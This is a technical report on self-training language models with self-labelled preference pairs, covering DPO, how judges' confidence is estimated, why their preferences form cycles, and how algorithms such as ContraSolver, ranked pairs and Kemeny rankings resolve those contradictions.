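# Confidence-Weighted Preference Data in Self-Training: How Reliable Are the Weights for Resolving Contradictions?

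## Self-training on preference pairs and the case for confidence weights

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer and less likely to produce the other. Human annotators do this well but are expensive, and since 2024 many researchers have used the model being trained as the annotator instead. In this method, called self-training on preferences, the model writes the answers, labels them, trains on its own labels, and repeats the process.

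The labels from such a loop sometimes contradict each other. A model may rate A above B, B above C, and C above A. A common remedy is to discard the less confident of the conflicting labels or give them less weight in training. Whether this helps depends on how well confidence predicts which labels are correct.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label indicating which is better. The model that supplies the label is called the judge. Absolute scores would carry more information than this label, but people assign them inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing annotators two outputs at a time.

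To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that ties them to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Equivalently, the score gap is the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)), so adding the same amount to both scores does not change p.

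Because scores are numbers, they always fall into an order, so the Bradley-Terry model can only treat a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as noise around that order. The model also gives each preference a probability, which a label omits. A judge that gives A a 51% chance and a judge that gives it 99% both record the label "A".

### Direct preference optimization

The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model with reinforcement learning to give high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one stage is enough. Its method, DPO, is the training step in most of the self-training loops relevant to this report.

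The derivation is short. For any reward r, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually the model as it was before this training), and β sets how much drift costs. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and Bradley-Terry needs nothing but that difference. For a pair in which A has the label "better", this leaves the loss

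L = −log σ( β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) )

Training lowers the average of L over all pairs. The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the answer has become relative to the reference. If β = 0.1 and training has made A about 148 times more probable and B about 148 times less probable, the two logarithms are 5 and −5, so the implicit rewards differ by 1. The model then implies a 73% chance that A is better, and the loss on this pair has fallen to 0.31 from 0.69, its value when the model equals its reference.

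Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient that each pair contributes. It contains a factor σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)), where r̂ is the implicit reward, and this factor is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair against its label. This is useful when the label is right, because the model learns most where it is most mistaken. But the loss has no term for uncertainty about the label, so it treats wrong labels the same way.

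### One round of self-training

The loop in its present form goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. A model wrote the grading examples, but the team kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings, so human judgement enters the loop here.

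1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, under instructions that add up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times per answer, and the average counts.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the pair drops out.
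5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model begins the next round.

The model labels each pair itself, without human review. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. (They count three iterations because they include the initial fine-tuning on the starting data.) The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, rose from 9.94% before the first round to 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

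That last result made the idea attractive, since a judge that improves with training could supply better labels each round. However, the held-out pairs consist of human-written answers, so 81.7% is not the share of correct labels on the model's own output. Average answer length also more than doubled over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the gain in win rate. Nor does the judge always keep improving. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the agreement between a self-rewarding baseline's judge and humans peaked at the second of four iterations. Agreement also depends heavily on the wording of the grading instructions. Before the model had any training as a judge, Yuan and colleagues measured 65.1% agreement with human rankings under one set of instructions and 26.6% under another.

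Smaller models often grade answers badly when asked to, so *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) labels pairs using the implicit rewards of a 7-billion-parameter model, preferring the answer with the higher reward. In its general description of the loop, which fits nearly all variants, each round has a labelling step that chooses the labels while the model is held fixed, and a learning step that trains the model while the labels are held fixed. Human feedback, feedback from a stronger model and self-reward differ only in where the labels come from. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, starting with 2,000 human-labelled pairs and then running three rounds on roughly 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts without human labels.

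By 2026 the loop had spread well beyond chat. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies it to individual steps of mathematical reasoning. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and evaluates them, because open-ended questions have no answer key and human annotation of long reports is prohibitively expensive. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models that reason about sound. A copy of the model compares each reasoning path with the others in its group, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The path's average score is used as a reward for reinforcement learning, along with a reward for the final outcome. *DRACO* (2026) includes a variant for long agent tasks in which the model being trained replaces the separate judge, GPT-5.4, and scores its own runs with three calls per run.

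Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, observe that the same recipe improves models in some settings and makes them much worse in others. They point out that most self-rewarding systems use the same parameters to produce answers and to judge them, so every update changes both.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Wang and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without a measure of confidence. Two answers are both good, and human readers can hardly tell which is better. The self-training loop still has to choose one, and DPO then trains on that choice as though it were a fact. A confidence measure is meant to distinguish near-ties like this from clear preferences. Researchers estimate confidence in several ways, and the resulting numbers do not all measure the same thing.

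- Token probabilities. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, end the judging prompt at the point where the next token (a word or piece of a word) must be "A" or "B", and read off how strongly the model leans to each. They then swap the two answers and average the readings, so that a fixed liking for the letter A cancels out. If an answer gets 90% under the letter A and 40% under the letter B, the plain average is 65%. This measures the lean of the model's next-token prediction.
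- A stated percentage. The judge writes "80% sure" next to its verdict. This measures what the model generates when someone asks about its certainty, and the figure is generated text like the verdict itself.
- The share of repeated votes. The judge answers the same question many times with some randomness in the sampling, and the confidence is the fraction of runs that agree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes the same device for scores, with an average over repeated samples. It measures how stable a verdict is under resampling. CREAM uses a relative of this, in which the model from the previous round ranks the answers too and the confidence comes from the agreement between the two rankings.
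- The difference of implicit rewards. Kim and colleagues put this difference through the sigmoid and read the result as the probability that one answer is better. It measures how much more training has raised the probability of one answer than of the other, and nobody has to ask the model for an opinion. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) drops the reference model and uses the bare difference in log-probability, which measures only how much likelier the model is to write one answer than the other.
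- The margin of a trained scorer. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, fit a small model to human-labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry rule and let it label the rest. Their confidence is 2(σ(d) − 0.5), where d is the gap between its two scores, so that a tie counts 0 and a very wide gap counts nearly 1. It measures how far apart the scorer places the answers. Since the scorer is a separate model with human training data, this is a neighbour of self-training and not an instance of it.

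The choice of judge also determines what kind of contradiction can occur. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of conversational models in production, uses both pointwise scorers, which give each answer its own number, and pairwise scorers, which compare two answers and pick one. One set of pointwise scores always yields an order, so a cycle requires pairwise verdicts. Pointwise scores can still conflict between runs or between successive versions of a model.

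### The argument for confidence weights

A confidence becomes a weight once it decides how much a pair counts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a compact way to express this. Let p be the probability that the true preference points the way the label does, and let w be the chance that the labelling process passed the true preference on correctly, as opposed to reversing it. The observed label then has probability

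w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

With w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. Between 1/2 and 1, the pair counts for less. At 1/2, the expression equals 1/2 whatever p is, so the pair has no effect on training, just as if it had been dropped. Below 1/2, the model learns the opposite of the label.

The remaining problem is finding a good w for each pair. When humans supply the labels, w is usually based on agreement between annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree. A self-training loop has only one model, or a few versions of it, instead of a panel of annotators. The case for using that model's own confidence to resolve its contradictions rests on four premises.

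1. A contradiction contains at least one wrong label. If there is a true order among A, B and C, a cycle through all three must go against it somewhere, and there is an error to find.
2. Of conflicting labels, the more confident one is more often right. It need not be right every time, but picking by confidence has to beat picking at random. Zhang and colleagues build their algorithm on this assumption.
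3. The errors are not all produced by one shared bias. A judge that favours the longer answer in every comparison ranks A, B and C by length without any contradiction, and may do so with high confidence.
4. Training on the result leaves premises 2 and 3 true in the next round. The next judge is the model that has just learned from these labels, so its confidence has to stay informative, and its errors varied, after each update.

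## Contradictory preferences and whether they are errors

The case for confidence weights is based on the premise that at least one label in a contradiction is wrong. This holds when the answers have a strict true ranking, but not when answers are tied or when the labels combine several people's views or several criteria.

### The preference graph

A preference graph can reveal contradictions in a set of labels. It has a node for each answer to a prompt and, for each label, an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one. A ranking fits the labels if every arrow runs from a higher-ranked answer to a lower-ranked one. Such a ranking exists exactly when the graph has no cycle, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

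If a ranking fits every label, there can be no cycle, because every arrow goes down the ranking and a route that only goes down cannot return to its start. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. We can start at any answer and keep moving to one that beats the current answer. No answer can come up twice, because that would be a cycle, so we must eventually reach an answer that nothing beats. We put this answer first, remove it from the graph, and repeat with the rest. The order of removal is a ranking that fits every label.

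When the judge compares every pair and declares no ties, checking triples is enough to detect whether its preferences contain a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Most measurements therefore count cyclic triples. But these can appear only if the judge makes enough comparisons. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues keeps one pair per prompt, so its preferences for a prompt cannot form a cycle, even if the label is wrong.

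A judge's preference probabilities can conflict even when its rankings are consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up, so 73% for A over B and 73% for B over C imply 88% for A over C. A judge that gives 55% instead still ranks the answers A, B, C, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three probabilities. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this soft non-transitivity and measure it by the distance between the observed and implied probabilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had 68% against Claude 3 Opus. These rates imply 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. The discrepancy is small, but confidence weights come from probabilities of this kind, so a weight can be wrong even in a preference graph with no cycles.

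### Order flips, cycles and conflicting methods

Researchers use "inconsistency" for several things. An order flip occurs when a judge picks A if A comes first in the prompt and B if B comes first. It involves a single pair, and averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes it, often leaving a probability near 50%. A cycle involves at least three answers and can remain after that averaging.

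Two scoring methods can also disagree. A model may grade A at 4 out of 5 and B at 3, then choose B when it compares them directly. The two rankings can differ even when neither contains a cycle, and a model's stated verdicts can disagree with its implicit rewards in the same way. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges both compare and grade the same summaries, and used the two sets of verdicts for separate reliability tests.

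Counting order flips as cycles distorts the cycle rate. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgements of how engaging a dialogue reply is, with six replies per dialogue. Six replies form 20 triples, and at most 8 of these can be cyclic if each pair has one verdict, so a true cycle rate cannot exceed 0.40. The reported rate probably includes order flips.

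### How often judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged the resulting probabilities. They then examined four trios of models closely. The models in one trio differed widely in quality (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B and Mistral 7B), while those in another were nearly equal (Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4).

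For their headline rates, they treat any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and count combinations such as "A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C" as violations. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 3.98% of instructions for the wide-gap trio and 8.45% for the near-equal trio, while GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed between 20.87% and 22.86% throughout. Without the tie band, only strict cycles count as violations, and both judges' rates fall below 3%.

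More recent judges show the same split between strict cycles and violations that involve ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays that humans had already rated. They recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the two texts changed the verdict. The rate of strict cycles rounded to zero at the reported precision for all six models, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples contained a violation involving ties.

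*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports higher percentages. It excludes triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, making the third verdict irrelevant. This exclusion shrinks the denominator, which raises the percentages.

| Source | Judges | Material | Strict cycles | Violations including ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | General instructions | 0.25–2.86% | 3.98–8.45% |
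| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | General instructions | 0.25–1.99% | 20.87–22.86% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, 24B parameters and up where known | Summaries, for coherence | 0.8–4.1% | – |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% of testable triples | – |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models | School texts and essays | 0.0% | 3.6–29.3% |

Some figures are much larger. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers involved in some combination of cycles and ties, not the share of triples.

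Cycles can be rare on average but concentrated in a few places. Gupta and Kumar used 30 documents with eight summaries each, or 56 triples per document. For coherence, at most 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On its worst document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 30.4% of triples, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. A self-training loop that compares many answers per prompt would therefore encounter contradictions on a large share of its prompts, even if its judge is rarely inconsistent on any given triple.

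### What drives them

Near-equal answers are the best-supported cause of contradictory preferences. For GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles were about eleven times as common in the near-equal trio as in the wide-gap one. Gupta and Kumar found the same pattern across criteria. The summaries in their data are nearly all fluent, so they differ little in fluency, and Llama 3.1 70B produced a cycle on 66.7% of documents when judging fluency, compared with 33.3% when judging coherence.

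Non-transitivity is closely associated with position bias. In the near-equal trio, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdicts on all three pairs when the answer order was swapped for 217 instructions, and only one of these was non-transitive, even with ties counted. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 (11%) were non-transitive. Averaging over both orders also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. However, the counts do not separate the effect of position bias from that of how close the answers are, because verdicts flip mostly on close pairs. For example, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs of school texts that humans rated furthest apart, and on 66% of the closest pairs. The 588 instructions therefore probably have closer answers as well as more position bias.

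The evidence on weak reasoning is mixed. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that intransitivity gets worse with weaker judges. Xu and colleagues' rates with ties fit that pattern, but by their strict rates, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo in two trios and fewer in the other two. Position bias affected GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96% of instructions, so after averaging, most of its probabilities were near 50% and counted as ties. Its high rate with ties therefore mostly reflects an inability to tell the answers apart.

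Asking a judge to reason before its verdict does not remove cycles either. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning on the near-equal trio, it gave stable verdicts under swapping on 301 instructions, up from 217, but strict cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's hidden criteria, and that these need not combine into a single order.

### When a cycle does contain an error

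Suppose the true order is A, B, C, with no ties. Premise 1 then holds, but the error can still be hard to find. In the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A", one label is wrong, and reversing it restores the true order. In the opposite cycle, "A over C, C over B, B over A", two labels are wrong, and reversing any one of the three labels gives a consistent but false ranking.

Most errors never show up as cycles at all. Let each label be wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the A–C label alone is wrong, or if it alone is right:

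P(cycle) = ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.2, 49% of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only 16% are cyclic, so two thirds of the triples with errors are still consistent. If the only wrong label is between neighbours in the true ranking, such as B over A, the three labels still form a valid ranking.

Observed cycles are too rare for errors to be independent and evenly spread. By the same formula, a cycle rate of 4.1% would correspond to an error rate of about 4%. Even at its best, the judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop disagreed with human rankings on 18% of held-out pairs, and independent errors at that rate would make 15% of triples cyclic. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different models and tasks. Errors may cluster on close pairs, where a single mistake usually just swaps two neighbours. Alternatively, the judge may consistently apply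 a different standard from humans, which would produce many errors but few cycles. Methods that look for errors in contradictions would then miss many of them.

Gupta and Kumar tested whether removing cycles brings a ranking closer to human judgement. For each judge, they computed the ranking of eight summarization systems that contradicts the fewest of the judge's verdicts, and compared it with a ranking by number of wins. Removing cycles improved agreement with the human ranking for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for two. Each change involved only one pair of systems out of 28, so the test could easily miss a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

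### Cycles without errors

If three answers are equally good and the judge has to pick a winner from each pair, each verdict is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, which gives the 25% baseline. None of these labels is wrong, because no answer is better than the others.

A judge can violate transitivity while accurately reporting what it can detect, if some of its verdicts are ties. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 10, 9 and 8, and a judge can only detect differences of 2 or more. It will report ties between A and B and between B and C, but correctly prefer A to C. Brocai and Becker argue that many of the violations they counted may be of this kind. They also note that under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by exactly the gap in scores, so a reversal between near-equals changes it very little. Consistent with this,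 Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs of school texts, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its final ranking correlated with the human one almost as well (0.68 against 0.69). In self-training, discarding one label from a cycle of near-ties therefore does little harm and brings little benefit.

Pooled preferences are a more serious problem, because there the preferences in a cycle can be strong and real. The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three answers:

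| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, and each of the three majority labels is correct, but together the labels form a cycle.

A model trained on many people's labels could reproduce these majorities. If its confidence is accurate, it assigns 67% to each of the three labels, so confidence can't determine which one to drop. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three labels with equal weight gives A, B and C the same score, and so predicts 50% for every pair. Dropping one label produces a clear ranking, but that ranking contradicts two thirds of the voters on the dropped pair.

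How common such cycles are depends on how voters' rankings are distributed and how many answers there are. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a set of majority preferences if it always gives the majority's choice the higher score, with no further condition on how scores relate to percentages. They prove that, without ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majorities form no cycle. This is the ranking result from above, with majorities as the arrows. They then let at least three voters draw their rankings at random and show that the probability of a cycle among n answers is at least

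1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty as n grows. The result holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also when some answers are more popular than others, as long as their popularity stays within fixed bounds.

The theorem is less alarming for self-training than it sounds, because most individual triples of answers could still have a clear majority order. Liu and colleagues show only that no scalar reward can be expected to represent a large population's preferences over many answers. Under the theorem's fixed bounds, no answer can stand arbitrarily far above the rest as more are added, and a single cyclic triple anywhere in the set counts as a cycle. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide voters among the six rankings give a cycle.

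The voters in the table could also be criteria. Suppose the answers rank A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for brevity. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria will produce the same cycle, and every label will follow its rule correctly. Xu and colleagues propose something like this to explain the cycles that position bias does not. Their direct evidence is thin, since the standard prompt produced only one non-transitive case in which every verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and no prompt they tried produced more than ten.

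### Errors without cycles

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, but its labels can all be wrong. For example, it might compare three answers to a simple factual question: a correct one of five words, one of fifty words with a small mistake, and one of three hundred words that is mostly invented. It would label all three pairs incorrectly without contradicting itself.

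Such a judge would pass the other consistency checks too. Swapping the order of the answers does not change their lengths, so its preference would stay the same. If its log-odds are proportional to the difference in word count, they add up exactly as the Bradley-Terry model requires, so soft non-transitivity is zero. Its confidence would be highest where the lengths differ most, and a confidence weight would make those pairs count most in training.

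Real judges are not this extreme, but some results point in the same direction. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few strict cycles because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided its verdicts once averaging had removed its position bias. Mistral Small is a clearer case. In Gupta and Kumar's coherence data, nearly 96% of its triples were free of cycles, yet its ranking of systems agreed with the human ranking on only 15 of 28 pairs, barely better than chance.

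How much such a bias matters depends on which pairs it affects. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Rankings were much worse when the errors fell on pairs with a large difference in quality. So, at the same overall accuracy, a judge that uses length only to settle near-ties can still produce a good ranking, while one that lets length override obvious differences cannot.

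Consistency does carry some information when one compares different judges. Qian and colleagues estimated the reliability of eight open-weight models from their pairwise verdicts alone, without human labels. On summaries, the estimates correlated at 0.90 with how free each judge's verdicts were of cycles and at 0.72 with how well its ranking matched the human one. But they warn that a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for longer answers, can persist in the combined ranking, and one cannot tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority using the verdicts alone. A self-training loop is especially exposed to this problem because its judges are all versions of the same model.

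## Using confidence to decide which preference gives way

The simplest way to break a cycle is to overrule the label in which the judge had the least confidence. This rule is enough for a single cycle of three answers. But ten answers form 45 pairs, and the same label can belong to many overlapping cycles. A method must then also specify the order in which to break the cycles and how to weigh one high-confidence label against several lower-confidence labels that contradict it.

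### How ContraSolver works

ContraSolver, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, builds a preference graph for each prompt, decides which of the graph's edges (arrows) to overrule, and trains the model on some of the remaining edges.

1. The model answers the prompt under several different instructions, some of which make the answers worse on purpose. One instruction for writing summaries tells the model that it is a bad summarizer. The team collects ten answers, removes duplicates, clusters the rest by similarity and keeps one answer per cluster.
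2. The model compares these answers in pairs, in both orders. Its averaged confidence in the preferred answer becomes the weight of the edge. Edges below 0.51 drop out, because the model can barely tell the two answers apart.
3. The algorithm builds a maximum spanning tree, which is the heaviest set of edges that connects all the answers without a loop. To find it, one goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest, ignoring their direction, and keeps each edge that joins two groups of answers not yet connected.
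4. In the reverse loop, the algorithm goes through the remaining edges from lightest to heaviest. If an edge would complete a directed cycle with the edges in the graph so far, it becomes a "contradictory edge", and the other edges of that cycle become "heuristic edges".
5. In the forward loop, the algorithm goes through what is left from heaviest to lightest. It discards edges whose direction the graph already implies, adds the first edge that contributes something new, and returns to step 4.
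6. When no edges are left, DPO trains the model on the heuristic edges.

Suppose the model prefers A to B with a confidence of 0.9, B to C with 0.8, A to D with 0.75, D to B with 0.7, C to A with 0.6 and C to D with 0.55. The first three edges form the tree. In the first reverse loop, the algorithm overrules C over A because it forms a cycle with A over B and B over C. It keeps C over D for now because nothing in the graph places D above C. The forward loop then adds D over B. Together with B over C, this places D above C, so the next reverse loop overrules C over D. The final ranking is A, D, B, C, and DPO trains on three pairs: A over B, B over C and D over B.

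DPO does not train on the overruled pairs in either direction. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to correct these pairs by generalizing from the confident ones. The algorithm also leaves out edges that aren't part of a cycle, on the grounds that the model is already consistent about them, so a prompt without a cycle contributes no training data. Before training, Llama-2-7B-chat had contradictions on 13% to 22% of prompts, depending on the task, and Vicuna-7B on 20% to 33%. If the team followed the algorithm exactly, all the training pairs came from these prompts.

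The way step 2 averages confidence can change which edge is heavier. Zhang and colleagues describe the confidence as an average of logits, which for a choice between two letters amounts to averaging log-odds, but a cut-off of 0.51 only makes sense for probabilities. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 99% in one order and 50% in the other. The average of the probabilities is about 0.75, while the average of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.91. An edge with 80% in both orders would therefore be heavier than this one if probabilities are averaged, but lighter if log-odds are averaged.

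The paper includes a proof that an overruled edge always has a lower weight than the edges that overrule it. The proof relies on Lemma 1, which is worded too broadly. As worded, it applies to every edge of the initial spanning tree, but the argument shows only that an overruled edge is lighter than the tree edges on the same cycle. The broader claim fails, for example, when answers A, B and C form a triangle with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a fourth answer is compared with each of them at weights of 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53. The tree has to connect the fourth answer, so it includes the 0.55 edge, which is lighter than the overruled 0.6 edge. This error doesn't affect the algorithm, which needs only the narrower claim.

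### The same ranking as ranked pairs

Elections can produce cycles too, and *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) proposed a rule for resolving them, now known as ranked pairs. The rule starts with the pairwise contest that has the largest margin and requires the final ranking to agree with its result. It then goes through the other contests from largest margin to smallest, skipping any result that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

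If no two edges have the same weight, ContraSolver produces exactly this ranking. Neither paper contains this result, so a proof follows.

In ContraSolver, as in ranked pairs, a lighter edge can never overrule a heavier one. The two methods look different because ContraSolver starts with a whole tree, which may include quite light edges. Removing any tree edge t splits the tree into two parts, and t is the heaviest edge between them, since otherwise the tree would have used a heavier one. If ContraSolver is considering an edge from X to Y that is heavier than t, then X and Y must lie in the same part. Every edge that the forward loop has added so far is heavier still, so it must also have both ends in one part. This leaves t as the only connection between the parts, and a route from Y to X that crossed it would have no way back. Therefore, only edges heavier than the one from X to Y can overrule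 it.

Ranked pairs also accepts every tree edge, because no path of heavier edges connects its two ends, even ignoring direction, so accepting it cannot complete a cycle. ContraSolver's forward loop reaches each remaining edge only after it has dealt with all the heavier ones. Both rules therefore check each edge against the same heavier edges and make the same decision, except that the forward loop discards some edges that ranked pairs would accept. The graph already implies the direction of those edges, so discarding them doesn't change the ranking.

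The equivalence makes ContraSolver's behaviour easier to predict. For example, one edge with a weight of 0.99 overrides any number of edges at 0.98, because the rule never adds weights together. The tree and the two loops affect which pairs go into training, but a single pass through the edges from heaviest to lightest would be enough to produce the ranking.

It also gives ContraSolver a useful property from voting theory. Tideman wanted a rule whose result would not change materially if a near-copy of a candidate entered the election. In self-training, one model writes all the answers, often with little randomness, so near-copies are common. Clustering removes many of them, and ranked pairs offers some protection against the rest.

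When weights are equal, both the equivalence and the protection can fail, because the result then depends on which edge comes first. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) shows that a particular tie-breaking rule restores full independence from copies. Exact ties are unlikely when confidence comes from token probabilities. But if it comes from ten repeated votes, a majority can only have a share of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, so 45 pairs will produce many ties.

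### The most probable ranking

Condorcet, whose voting cycle appeared in the previous section, thought of votes as fallible judgements about a true order. On this view, the best way to resolve a cycle is to choose the ranking most likely to be true, given the votes. He proposed a rule for this, but according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, his method of breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three alternatives. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) gave the general solution. If every voter is equally likely to be right about every pair, the most probable ranking is the one that overrules the fewest individual votes. This is called a Kemeny ranking, after John Kemeny, who proposed the same criterion in 1959 as a measure of distance between rankings.

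A judge with confidence values is like a set of voters with different levels of accuracy. Suppose each label is right with a probability p equal to its confidence, that the errors are independent, and that all rankings are equally likely beforehand. A ranking's probability is then proportional to a product with one factor per label: p if the ranking agrees with the label, and 1 − p if it overrules it. Overruling a label therefore multiplies the result by (1 − p)/p. In logarithms,

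log P(ranking | labels) = constant − Σ log(p/(1 − p)), summed over the overruled labels

So the most probable ranking is the one with the smallest sum of log-odds over the labels it overrules.

Consider the triangle in which A beats B with a confidence of 0.9, B beats C with 0.8, and C beats A with 0.6:

| Ranking | Labels it overrules | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 | 51% |
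| C, A, B | B over C | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 19% |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 | 13% |
| B, C, A | A over B | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 9% |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 6% |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.56, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. ContraSolver and the most probable ranking agree here, as they do for any cycle of three with distinct weights, because reversing one label is enough to break the cycle and reversing the weakest label reduces the product least.

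But A, B, C has only a 51% chance of being the true order. The rows with A above B add up to 84%, down from the judge's original 90%, and the rows with B above C add up to 66%, down from 80%. ContraSolver passes both pairs to DPO as facts, although the second has a 34% chance of being wrong. It leaves out A over C, the reverse of the overruled label, even though that pair now has a probability of 70% and is therefore safer to train on than B over C.

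The contradiction causes only part of the decline. If the third label had been A over C with the same confidence of 0.6, there would be no cycle, but the probabilities would still fall to 87% and 73%. A strong label that puts B below A is some evidence that B is a weak answer, which makes B over C less likely. The contradiction accounts for the rest of the drop, such as the fall from 73% to 66% for B over C.

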